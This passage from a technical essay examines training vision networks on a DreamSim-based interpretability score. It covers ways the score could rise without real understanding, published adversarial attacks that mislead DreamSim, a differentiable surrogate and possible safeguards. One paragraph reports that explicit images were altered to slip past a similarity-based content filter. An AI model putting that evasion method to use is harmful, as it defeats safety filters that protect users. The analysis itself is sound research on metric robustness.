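Choosing among finished networks is the least demanding use of the score. Suppose that real differences in clarity between networks have three times the variance of the score's errors. A network that scores 0.04 above average is then really about 0.03 above it, so choosing it still brings a gain, though a smaller one than measured. Looking for clearer directions inside a finished network is similarly mild, since the network doesn't change. Repeated choice is riskier, because a search that tries hundreds of training recipes, keeps the best-scoring ones, varies them and starts again amounts to a slow form of training on the score.

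Stopping training early also leaves the training goal unchanged and uses the score only to choose which saved version to keep. But in the ResNet-50 whose training the researchers tracked, the score peaked after the first epoch, so choosing by score alone would select a network that had barely begun to learn. Adding a minimum accuracy would tend to select the earliest version that reaches it, because the score fell after that first epoch. Whether people would find that version clearer is unknown.

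Following a gradient means calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the score, shifting all the weights accordingly, and repeating this many thousands of times. The network then changes in whatever way raises the score most easily, so the second premise has to hold for networks unlike any that people have rated.

### How the score could rise without better understanding

The score's formula implies several easy ways to raise it, but nobody seems to have observed them in a network trained to raise the score.

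Training could make units detect simple features such as colours. People would predict these units' responses well, so their human scores would rise too, but the units need not contribute to the network's output. In a layer of 512 channels with an average score of 0.85, turning 100 channels into colour detectors that score 0.97 would raise the average to 0.873, even if the next layer ignored them. This increase is a fifth of the gap between the best and worst of the 835 surveyed networks. The score also rates each unit separately, so all 100 could detect the same colour.

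A unit could get a high score and still respond to many unrelated things at activations below its strongest. The score uses 400 photographs per unit, or 0.03% of the ImageNet training set. A unit that responds most strongly to 200 beagles gets a high score even if it responds at 90% of that strength to wheels, faces and staircases. The next layer can use those weaker responses.

The network could also move its complexity to places that the score does not cover. One is a direction spread over many units. Suppose the network signals "wheel" by raising 100 units at once, each by 5% of its maximum. This would hardly change which photographs activate any one unit most, but the next layer can add the units up, and their sum rises by five times a single unit's maximum. Another is the spatial pattern of responses within a channel, because the score uses only the channel's average over the image.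 The network could also use its first and last layers, which the survey skipped in every network.

The score could rise if obscure units became constant, because the survey leaves constant units out. A layer with 80 units at 0.90 and 20 at 0.60 would go from an average of 0.84 to 0.90 if the 20 became constant. A gradient would not lead there directly, because the average jumps only when a unit drops out. A search over training recipes could get there by accident, for example by favouring recipes that switch many units off.

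Finally, units could come to follow DreamSim's measure of similarity. A unit scores highest if its top photographs have nearly the same DreamSim vector and its bottom photographs share a very different one, so training on the score pushes each unit to match a direction in DreamSim's vector space. The unit becomes clear if people can see what the photographs DreamSim groups together have in common. Otherwise, it gets a high score but stays obscure.

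Only this last route breaks the match between machine and human scores:

| How the score rises | Would scores from people doing the standard task rise too? | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Units detect simple colours that the network ignores | Yes | Removing the units and measuring accuracy |
| Complexity moves to moderate activations | Yes | Queries that activate the unit less strongly |
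| Complexity moves to directions across units | Yes | Rating directions found by a new sparse autoencoder |
| Obscure units go constant | Yes, on average over the remaining units | Counting constant units |
| Units follow likenesses that only DreamSim registers | No | New human answers |

In the first four rows, the second premise holds but the third fails. People predict the rated units better without understanding the network better. Repeating the standard human experiment on a trained network would not be enough to detect this failure.

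### How easily DreamSim can be misled

DreamSim's vectors can change a great deal without any change that people can see. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) showed this in *LipSim* by altering images slightly to mislead DreamSim. They altered only the reference image in triplets from the test set of Fu and colleagues, and checked whether DreamSim still chose the image that people had chosen. They measured the size of an alteration as the square root of the summed squared changes to all colour values, with those values scaled from 0 to 1. DreamSim's agreement with people fell from 96.2% to 46.3% at a size of 0.5, 16.7% at 1.0 and 0.9% at 2.0. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, an alteration of size 0.5 typically changes a colour value by a third of one step on the usual 256-step scale.

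They also altered 500 ImageNet photographs, using changes of size 1.0, to push their DreamSim vectors as far as possible from those of the originals. The average distance between a photograph and its altered copy was about 0.6, so two pictures that look the same had an average similarity of about 0.4. The correct query in the terrier trial had a similarity of 0.55 to its positive images.

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, repeated the test on more similarity models, limiting alterations either to 4 of the 256 steps per colour value or to a total size of 3. To make models more robust to such alterations, they retrained CLIP to give an altered photograph nearly the same vector that the original CLIP gives the unaltered one. They did the same with DINO, then tuned both models on the human choices collected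 by Fu and colleagues.

| Similarity model | Agreement with people, unaltered images | Altered by up to 4 steps per value | Altered by a total size of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| LipSim, sturdiest version | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% |
| Retrained DINO | 95.0% | 78.2% | 79.2% |
| Retrained CLIP | 95.3% | 85.6% | 81.6% |

Ghazanfari and colleagues built the similarity model LipSim in response to their own findings. Its design guarantees that altering an image changes its distance from another image by no more than the size of the alteration, but LipSim agrees with people less often on ordinary images. The retrained CLIP loses less than one percentage point of agreement.

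Another experiment by Croce and colleagues is closer to the machine score, because it moves an image's vector towards those of a whole set of images. They tested filters that classify a photograph by finding the most similar one in a labelled collection, and altered explicit photographs so that their vectors moved towards the average vector of 16 harmless photographs. The filter based on DreamSim caught 95.6% of the explicit photographs before the alteration and 5.4% after it. The 16 images were not in the filter's collection, so the attack works without knowledge of the exact images in the comparison.

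These experiments do not show that training would make the machine score misleading. The standard score uses real photographs, which a network in training cannot alter. The network can only change which of the 1.28 million photographs activate a unit most. That is much less freedom than the experimenters had, and neither study measures how often DreamSim misjudges unaltered photographs of this kind.

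The risk is greater with synthetic explanation images, because their pixels depend on the network. Croce and colleagues started from a grey image and changed it to make its CLIP vector match that of a given photograph. The result looked like noise with ordinary CLIP but showed recognisable content with the retrained CLIP. A network trained to raise its score on synthetic images could therefore learn to produce patterns that DreamSim rates as similar but that mean nothing to people. Anyone training on synthetic images should first replace DreamSim with a more robust model.

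### What a differentiable version would need

Zimmermann and colleagues call for a differentiable approximation of the score but do not give one. The score as defined has no useful gradient because it depends on the network only through the ranking of photographs by activation, since the photographs' DreamSim vectors are fixed. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves each unit's 400 photographs in the same order, so the score stays the same until two photographs swap places, and then it jumps.

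The usual remedy is to replace the hard choice of top photographs with smooth weights. If a(x) is the unit's activation for photograph x, each photograph could get the weight

w⁺(x) = exp(a(x)/T) / Σ exp(a(y)/T),

where the sum runs over all photographs y and T is a constant. With a small T, almost all the weight falls on the top few photographs. The weighted average of the DreamSim vectors z(x) then takes the place of the positive set's average, ē⁺. Replacing a with −a gives the negative average, ē⁻. If the queries follow the same weights, the expected margin is the squared distance between the two averages, |ē⁺ − ē⁻|². Ignoring the sigmoid, the push on the activation for photograph x that comes from the positive side is

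(2/T) · w⁺(x) · (z(x) − ē⁺) · (ē⁺ − ē⁻).

Training would raise a unit's activation for photographs that DreamSim scores as more typical of the positive set than average, and lower it for less typical ones.

The earlier unit had five cats and four cars among its positive images. With similarities of 0.7 within each kind and 0.2 otherwise, the last product in this rule is about +0.025 for a cat and −0.031 for a car, so the unit would gradually stop responding to cars and become a cat detector. The best argument for training on the score is that it could separate mixed units inside the network itself, whereas a sparse autoencoder only finds cleaner directions afterwards. But the information about cars would have to move elsewhere in the network, and the rule does not ensure that it moves to another clear unit.

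Because of the sigmoid, training would focus mostly on unclear units. The sigmoid's slope with respect to the margin is p(1 − p)/0.16, which is 1.56 at p = 0.5 and 0.06 at p = 0.99, so the gradient is about 25 times larger for a trial at chance level than for a nearly perfect one. This is useful because networks differ mostly in their worst units.

The rarity of extreme photographs is a harder problem. Networks usually train on batches of a few hundred photographs, and a batch of 256 has only about a 4% chance of containing even one of a given unit's top 200. Researchers could use the nine strongest photographs in each batch instead, but these come from roughly the top 3.5%, or down to around place 45,000 in the full ranking. This would be a different score, closer to the harder version of the task, which might be an advantage because it would leave less room to hide complexity at moderate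 activations.

Alternatively, researchers could keep a list of each unit's extreme photographs and update it periodically by running the network on the training set. Between updates, a photograph that is not on the list could become one of those that activate the unit most strongly without affecting the score. Training also usually crops and mixes photographs, so the stored DreamSim vectors would no longer match them exactly. They would have to run DreamSim during training or feed the network unmodified photographs for this part of the loss.

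### An attempt with a different measure

Shen and colleagues have fine-tuned networks to raise an interpretability measure other than the machine score. Their measure is the share of a network's accuracy that remains when a classifier sees only the strongest concepts in an image. Computing it at every training step would take too long, so they trained on a simplified version. It replaces the concepts with 200 directions that the network learns during training, and it always removes the weakest 10% of their values. The loss is the ordinary classification error plus the error of a classifier that uses the remaining values.

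After 200 epochs of fine-tuning, all four networks they tested had become more accurate. ResNet-50 gained most, from 75.66% to 77.36%, and the other three gained between 0.2 and 0.5 points. The interpretability measure for ResNet-50 rose as well:

| | Before | After 40 epochs | After 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.66% | 76.44% | 77.36% |
| Simplified measure (the training target) | 0.9654 | 0.9776 | 0.9805 |
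| Original measure | 0.9533 | 0.9573 | 0.9583 |

The training target gained 0.015 but the original measure gained only 0.005, a third as much, even though the two formulas are closely related. The machine score is less closely related to human understanding than these formulas are to each other.

It is also unclear how much of the accuracy gain is related to interpretability. In a shorter run of 100 epochs, accuracy reached 77.07% when the method removed 10% of the values and 76.62% when it removed none. About two thirds of the gain therefore came without any removal, and some of it may come from longer training.

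The only evidence that interpretability improved is the measure itself, which involves no human judgement and does not rate single units. The experiment shows that networks can be trained for a measure of this kind without losing accuracy, but it does not show whether people would find the fine-tuned networks easier to understand.

### Possible safeguards

The simplest safeguard is an accuracy requirement, which any sensible training loss would include. It rules out networks that only detect colours, as well as networks like the heavily pruned GoogLeNets that scored well while guessing at random. It does not rule out clear units that the network ignores, because the accuracy can come from elsewhere in the network. Researchers could make the requirement stricter by applying an idea from Shen and colleagues to units. They would keep each unit's strongest responses, set the rest to zero, and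 measure how much accuracy remains. A network that had come to rely on moderate activations would lose far more accuracy than the same network trained without the score.

New human tests on the trained network are necessary, and they are affordable. The test would compare two networks, trained identically except that one has the score in its loss, by having people rate 350 units from each. This would cost no more than a similar comparison of a network's first and last training epochs. If human scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.011, so it would be clear if the machine score rose by 0.05 but the human score by only 0.02. The units should be drawn at random. The test should also include less extreme queries and a task in which people describe the unit, since the standard task misses most of the shortcuts for raising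 the score. If people did worse than predicted, their answers could also be used to retune DreamSim before the next round of training.

A second similarity model, kept out of training, would give a faster warning. If the score based on DreamSim rises and the score based on the other model doesn't, the units have probably been fitted to DreamSim's peculiarities. LPIPS and DISTS are available, but they predict the human scores of single units less well than DreamSim does. The retrained CLIP of Croce and colleagues looks more promising, but they did not test how well it predicts the human answers in IMI, so that would have to be checked first. It also probably shares some of DreamSim's mistakes, since both descend from versions of CLIP. And because a second model would enter the same formula, it could not reveal complexity that had moved to moderate activations or unscored directions.

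### Training for something other than the score

Researchers could avoid many of these problems by training models for a property that goes along with interpretability and keeping the score for testing. Colin and colleagues propose two such properties, based on their study of six vision transformers.

One is locality, the degree to which a unit responds in a confined part of the image. They measure it with the formula

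H = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1),

where x holds the n values of a unit's heatmap, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of their sizes and ‖x‖₂ the square root of the sum of their squares. H is 0 if the response is equally strong everywhere and 1 if it sits in a single place. On a grid of 14 by 14, a response spread evenly over a quarter of the places gives 0.54. Across the six networks, the rank correlation of locality with the plausibility of people's descriptions was 0.99, and with their agreement 0.82. The formula needs no ranking of photographs, so one could apply it to a unit's grid of activations and follow its gradient directly.

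The other property is coarse semantic alignment, the degree to which a network groups broad categories as people do. Colin and colleagues measured it with THINGS, the dataset of odd-one-out judgements, and found rank correlations of 0.84 or 0.85 with all three of their interpretability measures. On a second dataset the correlations were between 0.6 and 0.71 and not significant. Agreement with people on finer distinctions was not associated with interpretability. For the triplets of Fu and colleagues, on which DreamSim was tuned, the correlations were negative, between −0.33 and −0.47, but not significant. These results concern the networks under study rather than the similarity model that rates them, but they suggest that training a network to judge similarity as DreamSim does would not make its units more interpretable.

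The evidence for both targets is thin. The researchers tested nine properties on six networks, and nine independent tests at the usual threshold produce at least one false positive 37% of the time. The link between locality and plausibility is probably too strong to be a false positive, but in the IMI data, the concentration of a unit's response did not predict its human score. A correlation among existing networks also does not show what happens when someone trains for the property. For example, training for locality could produce a unit that always responds in the top left corner, which would be perfectly local but uninformative.

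DINOv3 comes closest to a trial of training for locality, because its objective explicitly promotes local features. People were more accurate at pointing to where its units respond than they were for its predecessor, DINOv2, but their descriptions of the two networks' units were about equally plausible. The two networks differ in more than their objective, and ViT-B/16, which had no such objective, did better on both measures. Colin and colleagues say further experiments are needed to determine whether training for locality reduces a network's ability.
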